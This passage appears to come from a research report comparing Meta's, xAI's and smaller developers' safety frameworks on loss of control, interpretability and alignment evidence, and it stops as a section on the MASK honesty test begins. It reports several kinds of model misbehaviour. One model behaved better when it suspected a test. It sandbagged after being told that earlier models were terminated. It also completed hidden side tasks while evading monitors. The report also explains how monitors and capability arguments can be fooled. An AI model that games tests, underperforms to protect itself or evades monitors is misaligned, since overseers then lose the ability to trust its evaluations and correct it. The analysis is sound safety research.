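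The first outcome is that Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen if AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than anyone can test for them. It could also happen if tests consistently fail to predict how a model behaves in use, for example because the model recognises the tests and adapts to them.

The second outcome is that Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation. The model either disables or corrupts its monitors (sabotage) or changes its behaviour to avoid detection (evasion). Meta separates the two because sabotage requires the technical skill to interfere with monitoring, whereas evasion only requires the model to appear compliant. It is also considering the loss of human oversight and the loss of containment, but regards the methods of testing for them as too immature to include yet.

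This is a sensible way to handle a risk that nobody can describe in detail, because Meta can already measure, without knowing a model's aims, whether the model outperforms its tests or evades a monitor. But keeping a control helps only if the control would have caught the problem. If a model misbehaves too rarely for pre-deployment tests to detect, Meta could fully preserve its ability to run those tests and still miss the danger.

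Interpretability would fit the first outcome particularly well, since activations might still be informative about a model that adapts to tests. Meta doesn't make this connection. Its near-term mitigations for loss of control are:

- better systems for detecting the behaviours in its threat scenarios;
- safety cases, written before models have the abilities that call for them;
- research on keeping models monitorable as they become more capable, and putting the results into practice;
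- ways of tracking how far autonomous AI research speeds up AI progress.

A safety case could include interpretability results, but Meta doesn't specify what evidence one must contain. Meta also doesn't define "monitorability", though its reports test it by having automated monitors read a model's actions, responses and chain of thought, so the research might never examine the model's internals. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta makes more practical use of legible reasoning by auditing the chain of thought to help detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

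On the five-job scale, interpretability at Meta falls under disclosure. If the company stopped all its interpretability work, it would lose only one way of finding out that it had something to disclose. Legible reasoning also falls under disclosure, but it is a safeguard against prompt injection and a research aim for addressing loss of control as well.

### Open weights and a closed model

In both versions of the framework, Meta also argues that an open approach to AI reveals more about "how a model works", which can lead to better understanding and more trust.

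For interpretability this is partly right. Outside researchers need a model's weights, or special access from its developer, to record its activations, train probes on them or steer the model. When Meta publishes weights, anyone can do this work without its permission, which may be more useful than a promise to disclose. But researchers still have to work out what the weights mean.

Muse Spark, the first model Meta released under version 2, is closed. Fortune (2026) covered its launch on 8 April, the day after Meta adopted the new framework. *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's change of strategy, reports that Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists the same omissions for its successor, Muse Spark 1.1. Outsiders can't examine either model's activations, and they know too little about the training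 to judge for themselves whether it reduced interpretability.

In 2025 Meta named model weights first among the things it shared, and said it intended to keep releasing models openly. Version 2 of its framework lists research papers and preparedness reports first, adds weights with the qualification "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework", and drops the statement of intent. A preparedness report contains only what the company decides to write, so it can't replace weights as a source of independent evidence.

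Keeping the weights private is defensible, because Meta concluded that Muse Spark would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and people who have a model's weights can train its refusals away. But Meta then can't count the benefits of openness in Muse Spark's favour, and its promise to disclose training that reduces interpretability matters more.

### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

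When it introduced version 2 of its framework, Meta said its reports would cover the limitations it was still working on and "where our evaluations fell short". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, nearly three weeks after the model's launch. That met the requirement for a report "in a timely manner", but outsiders could comment on it only after the public had started using the model.

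Meta was frank about the most important problem with its tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than it had seen in any other model. Meta disclosed this in the abstract and compared runs in which Muse Spark wrote that it suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. It reports that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, but the 20 include some in which the model showed no awareness, and the detailed comparison covers about ten.

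In all three evaluations, Muse Spark behaved better when it suspected a test. On a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer for lack of information, it correctly abstained 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time otherwise. Meta warns that other differences between the runs could explain this, but it is the pattern one would expect from a model that behaves better when watched, and Meta deserves credit for publishing it. None of the three evaluations influenced the launch decision.

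Meta was also unusually clear about the limits of its method. It relied on "black-box behavioral signals and verbalized reasoning" to detect strategic reasoning, and acknowledged that this could miss reasoning the model didn't write down or had obfuscated. It added that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and called this an "inherent epistemic limitation" of behavioural assessments. Meta says only that methods for understanding models' objectives will become increasingly important, and doesn't propose interpretability as a way around the limitation.

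Meta couldn't reliably tell whether Muse Spark had misaligned objectives, so it assumed that the model did and tested whether it could act on them unnoticed. This caution was appropriate, and it let Meta base its loss-of-control rating of moderate or lower partly on what Muse Spark was unable to do and partly on tests of its tendencies, such as how honest it stays under pressure.

The specific promise about training is harder to check. In its loss-of-control assessment and its discussion of evaluation awareness, where one would expect such a disclosure, Meta doesn't report any training change that reduced interpretability. There may have been nothing to report, but *Life After Llama* describes a plausible candidate, a technique that Meta calls "thought compression". During reinforcement learning, Meta penalised Muse Spark for using too many reasoning tokens, the units of text in which it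 writes its chain of thought. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to compress its reasoning, and then lengthened it again to improve further.

A penalty on length rewards the model for leaving out any step that a good answer doesn't need, and some of those steps might have been useful to a monitor. Unlike a penalty on suspicious content, it doesn't particularly reward hiding a plan. The reasoning passages that Meta reprints are in ordinary English, which is mildly reassuring, though Meta chose them.

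Better evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which researchers give a model a main task and a hidden side task. Without a monitor, Muse Spark completed both tasks in 36.2% of runs. It completed both undetected in 8.8% of runs when a monitor read its actions and responses, and in under 2% when the monitor also read its chain of thought. So the written reasoning was still informative after training, at least about goals that researchers had assigned. To find out whether training had made it less informative, Meta would have to run the same monitor on versions of the model from before and after the compression, a comparison it doesn't present with these results.

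Meta could easily have addressed the question directly. Elsewhere in the assessment, it says that it did not directly train Muse Spark to resist the high-pressure prompts used to draw out bad behaviour, which readers need to know to interpret the results. A similar sentence about whether training had penalised anything in the chain of thought would have helped just as much.

Meta has since published at least two more reports on the Muse Spark family. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that coordinates several agents to answer, and gives it the same risk ratings as Muse Spark. This version shows a gap in the wording of Meta's promise. Several agents may be harder for a monitor to follow than a single chain of thought, but Meta introduced the coordination when running the model, so it may not count as a change to the training process. Meta would then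 have to disclose the difficulty only if it recognised this as a known issue with its safety testing.

In the second report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta again rated the model's loss-of-control capabilities as moderate or lower. At that rating, Meta's framework requires no specific mitigations for loss of control, but the duty to disclose still applies.

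## xAI and the other signatories

xAI, which makes the Grok models, gives interpretability an even smaller role than Meta does. Its current framework doesn't mention it, although an early draft included a safeguard that works on a model's activations. Seven smaller signatories also have frameworks, and most of them deal with misalignment briefly or leave it out.

### xAI's first draft

In February 2025 xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* covering malicious use and loss of control. It proposed countering malicious users with refusal training, filters and possibly "circuit breakers", which it described as "Using representation engineering to interrupt model representations responsible for hazardous outputs". Representation engineering is a family of methods that directly read or alter representations, which are patterns of activations that stand for something, such as a topic.

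Circuit breakers are a form of training. A developer freezes one copy of the model and trains another on two sets of texts. On harmful texts, the developer penalises

max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the frozen copy's activations, h′ is the activations of the copy in training, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. On harmless texts, the developer penalises the distance between h and h′ instead. The trained model handles ordinary requests much as before, but when it begins to produce something harmful its activations move away from their usual path and the output tends to break down.

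Like the activation steering in OpenAI's appendix, this might stop a user who disguises a request. It only loosely counts as interpretability, since the developer has to know which texts are harmful but doesn't have to understand the activations. It also provides no evidence about the model's aims, and xAI proposed nothing similar for loss of control. Interpretability was an optional safeguard on the five-job scale in this draft, and only against misuse.

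For loss of control, xAI proposed to measure a model's "utility functions", meaning its preferences. The benchmarks would test whether a model valued gaining power, spreading systems similar to itself or protecting its values from modification. As example thresholds, xAI suggested that a model's preferences should have a correlation below 0 with coercive power and below 0.5 with non-coercive power. The 0.5 limit is lenient, because a model could clearly prefer outcomes that gave it more non-coercive power and still pass. Even so, this was xAI's most direct attempt in any version of its framework to measure a model's preferences.

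xAI cited research that infers such preferences from a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. This is behavioural evidence, which has the usual weakness that a model might recognise the test. xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

The draft may never have applied to a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally accompanies a new model, after committing to share evaluation results. They also note that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability. But the draft covered only models "not currently in development", and xAI (2025) later disclosed that Grok 4's training began in about September 2024. Of the models in that disclosure, only Grok 4.1 began training after the draft appeared, and xAI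 replaced the draft a few months later.

### What xAI changed in 2025

xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, three months later than it had planned. Circuit breakers and the utility benchmarks were gone. xAI didn't explain why, but the list of safeguards had also changed in kind. In February it contained measures that xAI "may potentially utilize", and in August it contained measures that xAI said it continued to "design and deploy". The simplest explanation is that xAI wasn't using circuit breakers. OpenAI's appendix is a list of possibilities, so a technique can stay on it without anyone putting it into practice.

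The August version treated the two kinds of risk very unevenly. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI named five critical steps at which it would restrict its models' help, and it set a limit of one answer per 20 restricted queries. For loss of control, it offered tests of honesty and sycophancy (excessive flattery) and a very permissive limit on dishonesty. It trained its models to be honest and to respect a ranking of whose instructions take precedence. It also used the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell them not to deceive users. That instruction is weak against misalignment because it works only on a model already inclined to follow instructions.

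xAI concluded that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. It argued that putting Grok on X, where anyone can comment on its answers, made the model's operations transparent. This is a reasonable way to find out that a chatbot flatters people or gets facts wrong. It is a poor way to find out whether the model would sabotage a research project, since the public sees only the answers and the model has little to gain from misbehaving in them.

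xAI was more candid about the weakness of its tests. It acknowledged that AI systems might develop values that conflict with humanity's interests, and that a model able to recognise a test "may change its behavior intentionally or unintentionally". The only remedy it mentioned was to build more realistic test environments.

Some commitments also became looser. Stelling and colleagues compare the February and August texts and find that xAI dropped its promise to have external red teams test its safeguards. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. In February it said it would notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, but in August it said it "may notify" them if it judged this warranted.

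The version of 30 December, which xAI wrote to comply with California's SB 53, left the discussion of loss of control almost unchanged. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and added that it reviews risks such as "oversight evasion" before rolling a model out extensively inside the company. xAI didn't describe how it would detect a model evading oversight, and it didn't mention interpretability.

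### The June 2026 version

xAI (2026) rewrote the framework with effect from 30 June, largely along the lines of the EU Code. It now covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its work on loss of control "centers around scalable model oversight", training against behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and the testing and red-teaming of AI agents in sandboxes.

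Scalable oversight usually means supervising models on work that people can't check unaided, often with help from other models. xAI doesn't explain what its version consists of. It could include monitors that read a model's chain of thought or even its activations, but xAI mentions neither kind. xAI discusses chains of thought only in the section on security, where it promises to prevent outsiders from extracting its models' reasoning traces on a large scale and using them to train competing models. That is a legitimate concern, but xAI doesn't use legible reasoning to show that a model is safe. It gives neither legible reasoning nor interpretability any of the five jobs.

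In the provisions that METR reproduces in its comparison of frameworks, xAI defines loss of control in the Code's own words. But xAI leaves out the Code's list of possible sources of this risk, which includes misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. It also dropped its own earlier sentence about AI systems developing misaligned values.

xAI also took over the Code's condition that a company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is a real improvement on paper. In December 2025 METR had not counted xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. But xAI has also removed its named benchmarks and all its numerical limits, including the one on dishonesty. It refers to "risk tiers" without describing them, so an outsider can't tell what would make a risk unacceptable.

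xAI's list of evaluation methods appears to come from the Code too. Its evaluations may include question sets, practical tasks, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. They may also include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad property so that they can study it. Model organisms come closest to interpretability, because researchers could use them to train and check probes for deception. xAI doesn't propose this, and they are equally useful for testing whether a behavioural evaluation catches a model that is known to deceive.

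xAI also borrows from outside the Code. Its definitions of manipulation risk and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk match those in Google DeepMind's framework almost word for word. DeepMind's framework also sets out illustrative levels of "instrumental reasoning", at which a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. xAI's framework has no equivalent levels.

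### "Speculative" scenarios

In one passage kept from the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI writes that "Exact scenarios of loss of control risks are speculative and difficult to precisely specify." It argues that many of these scenarios, such as a superintelligent system escaping its developers, assume abilities like hacking, which xAI already tracks as a misuse risk.

The argument has some merit. A model that can't break out of a sandbox or copy itself to another server is much less dangerous, whatever its goals, and a company can measure hacking ability more reliably than intentions. But tracking an ability is reassuring only while the ability is low. In August and December 2025, xAI could cite outside tests showing that its models remained below a human professional at offensive cyber tasks. In June 2026 it instead wrote that frontier models with suitable software tools can already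 meaningfully help develop exploits and plan attacks. xAI no longer had the evidence that had made loss of control seem remote, but it still called the scenarios speculative.

The difficulty of specifying scenarios is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because Meta faced the same difficulty and avoided it by defining loss of control as the failure of particular controls. Shortly after the new version of xAI's framework took effect, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. The breach fell far short of the havoc xAI describes, but it makes it harder to call models getting past their developers' limits "speculative".

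### Seven smaller frameworks

Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver also have frameworks. G42 is a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, Magic builds AI for writing software, and Naver is a South Korean internet company. The table describes the versions METR compared in December 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. The last column gives Stelling and colleagues' scores for "assurance processes", their term for measures against loss of control.

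| Company | Loss of control or autonomy | Safeguards | Closest to interpretability in METR's excerpts | Assurance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including automated AI research | Refusals, abuse monitoring, phased release | Automated monitoring of chains of thought | 5% |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | Alignment training, filters, protection against harmful fine-tuning | None | 10% |
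| NVIDIA | Autonomy affects which risks it considers, but is not a threat in itself | Restricted access to weights, limits on fine-tuning | None | 7% |
| Cohere | Excluded | Blocklists, classifiers, human review | "Human-interpretable explanation of outputs" | 0% |
| G42 | Not covered | Security and deployment measures that increase with capability | None | 2% |
| Magic | Autonomous replication, automated AI research | Refusals, monitoring of outputs | None | 5% |
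| Naver | Loss of control | Guardrails before release, monitoring afterwards | None | 0% |

METR quotes all seven companies on threats, security or safeguards, and none of the quoted passages mentions examining a model's activations or weights. On that evidence, none of the companies gives interpretability a role in its framework. The excerpts could omit a passing reference, but Stelling and colleagues scored the full texts, and scores of 10% or less make it unlikely that any of the seven had a developed plan for using interpretability against misalignment.

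The explanation of outputs that people can understand, in Cohere's entry, might be a list of the documents behind an answer or an account that the model writes itself, and neither would require studying the model's internals. Microsoft's entry concerns legible reasoning, which it uses "as appropriate" alongside other kinds of monitoring, so the safeguard is optional. Microsoft is the only one of the seven that METR quotes on legible reasoning.

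When these companies cover autonomy, they treat it almost entirely as an ability. At Microsoft, a model reaches the High level if it can complete general tasks equivalent to several days of human work, or most coding tasks at an expert's level. Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Magic defines autonomous replication as what a model could do if someone gave it its own weights "and prompted it to do so". A company can test for all of these without asking whether the model would do such things unprompted, so the frameworks hardly discuss evidence about a model's aims. Amazon lists "alignment training", but as a way to make models meet its design objectives for responsible AI and to prevent dangerous abilities from being elicited after release.

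Cohere at least explains why it leaves out autonomy and self-replication. Stelling and colleagues report that it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". The criticism is fair, but it is a weak reason for excluding the risk. Poor evidence about how likely a severe harm is would normally be a reason to test for it, and the companies that include autonomy have the same research.

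Naver makes loss of control one of its two main categories of risk and promises to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever their performance increases sixfold, which is a more definite schedule than most developers offer. But in the passage that METR quotes, its safeguards are only "appropriate guardrails" that must have proven effective, with no indication of what would prove it. Stelling and colleagues give only Naver, xAI and Cohere a score of zero for measures against loss of control. Naver and xAI are also the two that METR lists as covering loss of control, so naming the risk seems to be a poor guide to whether a company has prepared for it.

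### Signatories without a framework

Stelling and colleagues name the six signatories that had not published frameworks: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

Three of the six (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) are Chinese, and none of the twelve published frameworks came from a Chinese company. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, but neither is a signatory, so their framework doesn't fulfil any company's promise from Seoul. When a developer has no framework, outsiders have no published commitment of any kind against which to judge its models, but the absence isn't evidence that the developer doubts interpretability.

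### How two comparisons treat alignment evidence

METR's comparison has no category for evidence that a model is aligned. It analyses nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, halting conditions and accountability. It defines deployment safeguards as measures against "unauthorized use of a model's dangerous capabilities", that is, against misuse. All twelve companies therefore count as having deployment safeguards, including those that never consider a misaligned model.

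METR notes that some frameworks list deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives while secretly pursuing its own, as a concern. It argues that developers can detect and address such risks only during training, and so need conditions for halting development. This is too strong, since monitors could catch a deceptive model in use, but waiting until release may be too late. By METR's count, the four companies without such conditions in December 2025 were Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Both companies that explicitly listed loss of control as a threat therefore lacked the commitment METR considers most important for deceptive alignment, a closely related risk.

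Stelling and colleagues go further and score the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Vague promises ("we may consider") score lower than firm ones.

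| Company | Overall score | Assurance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 2% |
| Meta | 21% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 5% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% |

The median is 18% overall and 6% for assurance. The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and they predate Meta's second version and xAI's rewrite. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. Differences of a few points mean little, because the scale has only seven steps and the study's tables are slightly inconsistent.

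The assurance score comes from three criteria: credible plans for developing assurance processes, evidence that those processes would be sufficient, and a clear statement of the assumptions behind them. None of these is specific to interpretability. OpenAI scores highest, largely because it lists five possible claims about a misaligned model. Stelling and colleagues score these claims 50% as evidence, while noting that they describe desired behaviour and lack measurable thresholds. This is generous, since OpenAI lists what it would like to show without yet giving evidence for it.

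xAI's zero looks too harsh. Meta earned 25% for stating assumptions, because it had acknowledged that deception could make its test results unreliable. xAI made much the same admission in August 2025 when it wrote that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, and it received nothing. Equal treatment would still leave xAI with a very low score, since it had no credible plan for assurance.

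Alignment evidence also counts for very little of the total score. Assurance processes make up 30% of the score for mitigations, which is half of the score for treating risks, which is a quarter of the total, so they count for 3.75%. A related criterion, on whether companies set a standard that their assurance processes must meet, adds about 1.5%. A company could in principle score around 95% without offering any reason to think its models were aligned. This may be because the criteria were adapted from aviation and nuclear power, where inspectors don't have to worry about equipment deceiving them.

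Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score 74% on security measures, 40% on safeguards against misuse and 38% on assurance. The median score on misuse is 25%, and a typical company falls much further short of the best-practice score on assurance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean that good practices exist but companies haven't adopted them. This is doubtful for assurance, because the highest marks went to OpenAI's list of claims and to Google DeepMind's acknowledgement that assurance depends on assumptions. Another company could raise its score considerably by copying both into its framework, without gaining any new way to find out whether its model was misaligned.

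## Showing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

The simplest argument for a model's safety that doesn't require examining its internals is that the model is too weak to do the harm. If a model can't carry out a long cyberattack or get past a monitor, developers don't need to know whether it would try to. Developers have long made this argument about misuse, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI have extended it to misalignment.

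It has four premises:

1. To cause a particular severe harm, the model would need certain abilities.
2. In tests, the model showed that it lacked at least one of them.
3. The tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
4. Nothing will supply the ability after the tests, such as better tools, more training or help from another model.

If all four are true, the model can't cause the harm, whatever its aims. Developers need to show only that it lacks one necessary ability. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says a model would have to recognise a safety test, decide that a bad result served its aims, produce one, and avoid detection to invalidate the test by performing badly on purpose. A model that reliably fails at any of these steps can't invalidate the test this way.

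The third premise is the hardest to defend. A model that has a dangerous ability may still fail a test for it because its instructions were poor or because it did not try. The argument is meant to hold whatever the model's aims are, but it assumes that the model did its best on the test, which depends on those aims.

### OpenAI's claim and xAI's shortcut

OpenAI calls this claim "Lack of Autonomous Capability" and lists it first among five possible claims about a misaligned model. Its table lists safeguards as "Not applicable" because OpenAI would be relying on the model's limits rather than on anything it had added. The evidence would be tests showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. Those tests belong to Long-range Autonomy, for which OpenAI has not set a threshold. If a model completed most of a simulated attack and then stalled, OpenAI would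 have to decide for itself whether the model lacked the capability.

OpenAI takes reasonable care over the third and fourth premises. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and gives it the best available scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and memory. It also treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in use. This is the right attitude, but it is in tension with claiming that a model is incapable of something, which requires a ceiling.

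xAI relies almost entirely on the first premise when it argues that many loss-of-control scenarios assume abilities, such as hacking, that it already tracks. But "many" is not "all". Meta describes a scenario in which an organisation depends on AI so heavily that its staff gradually lose the skill to review or override the AI's decisions, which requires no hacking. A model with legitimate access to a company's code could also plant a flaw without breaking into anything.

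### Meta's two stages

Meta has the most developed version of the argument. Meta starts with relatively easy tests, called capability checkpoints. A model that meets none of them gets a rating of moderate or lower for loss of control. Any other model goes on to harder, more realistic tests, called enhanced evaluations.

| Ability | Checkpoint | Enhanced evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | Consistently completes, on its own, software tasks that would take a professional two or more hours | Completes research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or AI progress accelerates substantially |
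| Adapting to tests | Performs very differently on target and control benchmarks, in a test designed to draw this out | Recognises tests and adapts to them consistently while evading monitors |
| Pursuing a hidden task | Completes a main task and a conflicting side task, with little loss compared with the main task alone | Also identifies the monitors, and evades or disables them without detection |

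This is a sensible design, because a checkpoint that triggers too easily only makes Meta do some extra testing. The last two rows also rightly put the burden of proof on Meta, since a model reaches the enhanced level if it evades monitors or if Meta "cannot rule out" that it could.

The first row has no such clause. Meta does offer a measurable sign of accelerating AI progress, which is that models saturate at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of release. But by the time anyone could observe this, the acceleration would be well under way.

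If the enhanced evaluations suggest that a model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, Meta does further threat modelling and writes safety cases to decide whether the risk is High or Critical. From the checkpoints onwards, Meta considers what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

### How Muse Spark did

Meta's tests differ from those its framework describes. For the software checkpoint, Meta used the hard part of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Each of these tasks takes a person more than one hour, rather than two as in the framework. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of them, below the threshold of about 50%. Using shorter tasks was cautious because it makes the checkpoint easier to reach.

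Meta set a second threshold, winning a medal in 60% of attempts on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Muse Spark won one in 15.8% of attempts. It had 24 hours for each task but submitted its work after about four on average. Meta took this as a sign of limited ability, which is probably right, though a model that was deliberately underperforming could also submit early. Meta measured GPT-5.4 at 18.6% on the same benchmark, while OpenAI had reported 23.3%, and Meta thinks the difference may come from the scaffolds.

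Three months after Muse Spark's launch, Muse Spark 1.1 crossed the software threshold. According to Meta, it solved 24 of the 42 hard tasks (57%) at least once. Meta then ran further tests and kept the rating at moderate or lower.

Meta's reasons are not entirely convincing. One is that the model did not consistently match experts on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks taken from published papers. It beat the human state of the art on seven tasks, and its predecessor beat it on five. Meta argues that automating research would require reliable expert-level performance across diverse, open-ended problems. But a model that outperformed specialists on about a third of their tasks could speed up a laboratory considerably while people did the rest.

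Meta also notes that Muse Spark 1.1 trails Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or both on coding benchmarks. That comparison would be reassuring only if those models were known to be too weak to accelerate AI research. Meta doesn't report the test described in its framework, which is based on the work of its own senior research engineers, although AIRS-Bench may be a stand-in for it.

The hidden-task checkpoint is harder to judge. The first Muse Spark clearly missed it. On SHADE-Arena, it completed 81.7% of the main tasks on their own but 49.2% when it also had a side task, often because it finished the side task and submitted without returning to the main one. Muse Spark 1.1 completed both tasks in 45.2% of runs without a monitor, compared with 66.0% for the main task alone. Under Meta's framework, performance must be "substantially preserved", but the framework doesn't give a figure, so keeping about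 two-thirds of the original performance could count.

Meta relies instead on the result with a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. The monitor cut the success rate to 6.8%, but that is evidence about oversight as much as about the model's weakness. If the model's written reasoning became less informative, the same model might look much more capable of hiding.

### Two hours and three hours

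Meta's software checkpoint is now low for the strongest models, as METR's time horizons show. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon passed three hours, well above Meta's two-hour checkpoint.

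Whether such a model would meet Meta's checkpoint depends on what "consistently" means. A simple version of the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person would need, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of exactly three hours and β is 1. Then h is 12 hours, and the model should succeed on about 86% of two-hour tasks (12/14). That would be enough if "consistently" means 80%. If it means 95%, the longest tasks the model can do consistently take a person only about 38 minutes, and it falls well short of the checkpoint.

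METR's timings also come from people who are skilled but new to the particular problem, while Meta specifies a professional familiar with such tasks, who would probably finish sooner. A task that counts as three hours for METR might therefore count as two hours for Meta.

In practice, Meta's bar was much lower than either reading of "consistently". It counted a task as solved if Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded even once, and set the threshold at half the tasks. A model with a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability would very likely reach that threshold. The checkpoint therefore no longer rules anything out for the strongest models, and the argument rests on the enhanced evaluations, where Meta's standards are vaguer.

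### Models that underperform on purpose

Meta tested whether Muse Spark could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by telling it to do badly on chemistry and biology questions and to answer general-knowledge questions normally. Its scores fell by about 32 percentage points on chemistry and biology and by less than one point on general knowledge. This result meets the literal wording of the second checkpoint, which requires only a large difference between target and control benchmarks when a test is designed to produce one.

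Meta describes the model's ability to sandbag as "contained" because an automated monitor that read the model's reasoning caught more than 90% of the successful sandbagging, with a false alarm rate below 5%. When Meta gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same instructions, its score on the dangerous topics fell by only 2.6 points. It may have been unable or unwilling to sandbag selectively, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

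Sandbagging is more worrying when a model does it without being told to. Meta told Muse Spark, in increasingly alarming terms, that its test results would affect its future. In the harshest version, Meta said that earlier models had been terminated for showing too much expertise. Scores fell significantly on two of the six sets of questions about dangerous topics, and the average across all six fell by 2 to 4 points. General-knowledge scores didn't change. Meta calls this emerging evidence of "self-directed sandbagging".

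The model's reasoning makes the result more convincing. Under the harshest prompt, a monitor found Muse Spark considering how to limit or hide its abilities in 15.2% of cases, up from 2.2% under the mildest. In those cases, it was much more likely to miss a question it had previously answered correctly. A version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training reasoned this way in 30.1% of cases, but its scores fell slightly less. Meta interprets this to mean that the newer model thinks about the test and then usually answers honestly, which fits the scores.

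A drop of a few points wouldn't hide a very dangerous model, but it could hide one near a threshold. If Muse Spark 1.1 had deliberately failed three of the programming tasks it solved, it would have solved exactly half of them and would not have triggered the enhanced evaluations, which Meta's rule requires only for "over half".

Meta's main cross-check compares a model's scores with those of other models of similar general ability, and Muse Spark's scores were about as high as expected. This comparison would probably catch a model that was hiding most of its capabilities, but it would miss a small shortfall or one that the comparison models shared.

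### OpenAI's upper bound

OpenAI's two remedies for sandbagging are better testing and a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Fine-tuning may be the best way to improve testing, because training a model on similar tasks with known answers rewards it for showing what it can do.

OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate the upper bound. One way would be to count wrong answers as correct if a monitor flags them as possibly deliberate. Suppose the threshold is 500 correct answers out of 1,000. If a model gets 450 right and the monitor flags 100 of its wrong answers, the upper bound is 550, so the developer would have to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If the monitor catches 90% of deliberate errors, it has missed about 11, and the bound rises to 561.

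The 90% detection rate might be too high, because developers measure such rates on models that testers have told to sandbag, and a model that sandbags for its own reasons might hide it better. If nobody can estimate how many deliberate errors the monitor misses, the only safe upper bound on the model's true score is 100%. The developer would then have to assume that the model has the ability, and could no longer argue that it doesn't. Researchers might be able to tighten the bound by looking in the activations for signs that a model knows an answer it isn't giving, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Meta's proposes this.

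### After a model crosses the line

Even a sound argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous doesn't hold for long. Meta could say in April 2026 that its model fell below the software threshold, but by July it couldn't. In August OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which made it hard to claim that the model couldn't act autonomously. The company turned to strengthening its "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards" throughout training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

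Once a model is capable enough to cause a given harm, its developer needs evidence that it wouldn't, or that people and other systems would stop it. The checkpoint results provide neither. Meta's plan to develop safety cases before its models have the abilities tested in the enhanced evaluations is therefore a good one, because a company that waits will already have a dangerous model while it looks for a new argument.

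Meta's definitions may favour evidence about what a model is able to do over evidence about its intentions. If a model is High or Critical, Meta must bring the risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model, which it defines as one that "could not substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. Restricting what a model can access fits that definition fairly easily, but evidence of good intentions does not, because a well-intentioned model may still be able to contribute.

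## Testing behaviour for deception and other bad tendencies

xAI and Meta both look for evidence about a model's propensities by testing its behaviour, and both have published numerical limits for the results. The limits rest on two tests. MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure, and the agentic-misalignment test measures whether an AI agent turns against the company it works for.

### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

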